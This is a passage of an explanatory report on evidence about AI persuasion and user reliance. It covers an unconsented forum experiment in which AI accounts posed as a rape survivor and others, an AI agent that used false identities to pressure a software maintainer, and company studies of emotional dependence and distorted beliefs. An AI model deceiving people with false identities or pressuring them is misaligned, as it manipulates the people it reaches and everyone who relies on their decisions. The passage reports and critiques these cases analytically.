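The comparison with people is the weakest part of the result. The researchers randomised the kind of AI reply, but not whether a post went to a human or an AI persuader. Human commenters chose when to reply and how much effort to make, and many may have written only a quick objection. A fairer test would have assigned motivated human writers to the same posts at the same time, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with debaters in their text conversations.

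A delta also doesn't necessarily mean a lasting change of belief, since people can award one for a partial change of mind. The forum also attracts people who are willing to reconsider. But the participants were unpaid, which partly answers the objection that persuasion experiments use a captive audience. The one-point gap between personalised and generic replies is consistent with the small effect of personal information in the British experiments.

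#### Consent and false identities

The forum's moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent and had broken a rule against undisclosed AI content. Some accounts used made-up personal histories, including those of a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers replied that they had reviewed every comment for harm and that telling users about the AI would have made the test unrealistic. After the protests, they decided not to publish the paper, so it did not go through peer review.

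The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. Readers may have given an argument more weight because it seemed to come from someone with relevant personal experience, so part of the effect may have come from the lie about the source. The experiment does not show how well the same arguments would have worked if labeled "written by AI".

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a more targeted use of false identities, in which an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks by itself, used them to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. Maintainers decide which changes go into a program, so persuading one can affect everyone who uses the program.

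False identities can make one source look like several independent ones, so a maintainer who counts supportive messages may be misled. The Royal Majesty's officers faced a similar problem when their chart, map and alarm all agreed because they drew on the same data. A maintainer who inspects the proposed change does not need to know how many people really support it. The refusal shows that such pressure can fail, but a single attempt is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

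### Large samples of real conversations

Chatbot companies can look for worrying patterns in far more conversations than reporters or courts will see. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how often users showed signs of emotional reliance. It counted signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, but not ordinary friendly use.

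OpenAI found possible signs of heightened attachment in about 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages. The share of users is higher because one such message is enough to count a user. OpenAI reported around 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studied a wider set of ways in which people might give up their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers filtered out conversations in which people were unlikely to give up their judgement, such as purely technical ones. They then had an AI model rate the rest for severity and checked its ratings against human judgements.

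| Possible effect on the user | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a suspicion that has little evidence behind it | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | The user lets the chatbot decide whether their partner is a bad person | About 1 in 2,100 conversations |
| Distorted actions | The user sends a personal message the chatbot wrote, although it does not reflect what they want | About 1 in 6,000 conversations |

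These rates measure the potential for harm, not confirmed harm. A classifier can detect that someone asked Claude to write a difficult message and accepted the draft unchanged, but usually not whether they sent it or whether it said exactly what they had wanted to say. Milder cases were more common, at roughly one in 50 to one in 70 conversations.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also found that users tended to rate conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than others. Ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that people had acted on the chatbot's judgement, and some of these people expressed regret. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. This resembles the experiment in which people trusted a chatbot that confirmed a conspiracy theory more than one that challenged it. A company that relied on user ratings might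 notice bad messages to a partner sooner than false beliefs.

#### How rare events magnify errors

When something is rare, a classifier with few errors can still produce a misleading count. Suppose 50 conversations in every 100,000 involve real dependence, and a classifier finds all 50 but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 150 conversations, two-thirds of them wrongly. If it misses half of the real cases but wrongly flags none, the count will be 25. OpenAI acknowledged that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can substantially change its figures.

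Definitions also affect the results. OpenAI counted weekly users and messages, while Anthropic counted conversations, so comparing their rates would not show whose chatbot causes more reliance. Each company also studied its own product and chose what to publish. Outside researchers with access to suitably protected data could test whether another reasonable definition gives very different results.

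### Comparison groups and unreported cases

Studies of chatbot conversations can measure how often a pattern occurs, but unlike the randomised trials of personal advice and petitions, they have no comparison group to show whether the chatbot caused it. For example, a lonely user who sends a worrying message may have been lonely before using the chatbot.

Accident investigations have a similar limit, although they often provide good evidence of how a particular failure happened. A proper check against the Loran-C position could have revealed the Royal Majesty's error, but this does not establish how much more often ships run aground when crews rely on GPS alone.

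Suppose 1,000 ships make the same voyage. The crews of 900 rely on GPS alone, and the crews of the other 100 cross-check it. If two of the 900 run aground and none of the 100 do, investigators will find overreliance in both cases. But even if cross-checking made no difference, there would be about an 80% chance that neither grounded ship was among the 100. To tell whether cross-checking helps, investigators would also need to know how crews behaved on safe voyages, and probably on many more than 1,000 of them.

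The same problem applies to deaths after conversations with chatbots. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect, so the existence of several lawsuits cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. A chatbot could contribute to one person's death and help another person stay alive, but only the first case is likely to lead to a lawsuit.

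The danger could be larger than the known cases suggest, because some harm may go unreported. People who do not notice an influence, like most of the shoppers whose chatbot hid its intent, have no reason to complain about it. A family may never find the conversations that preceded a bad decision. Companies may record a near miss only internally, or not recognise it as one.

Unreported benefits are just as easy to miss. GPS has presumably prevented many ships from running aground, but accident investigators don't study uneventful voyages. Companies could measure some of these effects by introducing a safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users at different times. If a reminder to consult another person reduced signs of dependence in the first group before the second group received it, that would be much better evidence that the reminder worked than a fall in the overall rate.
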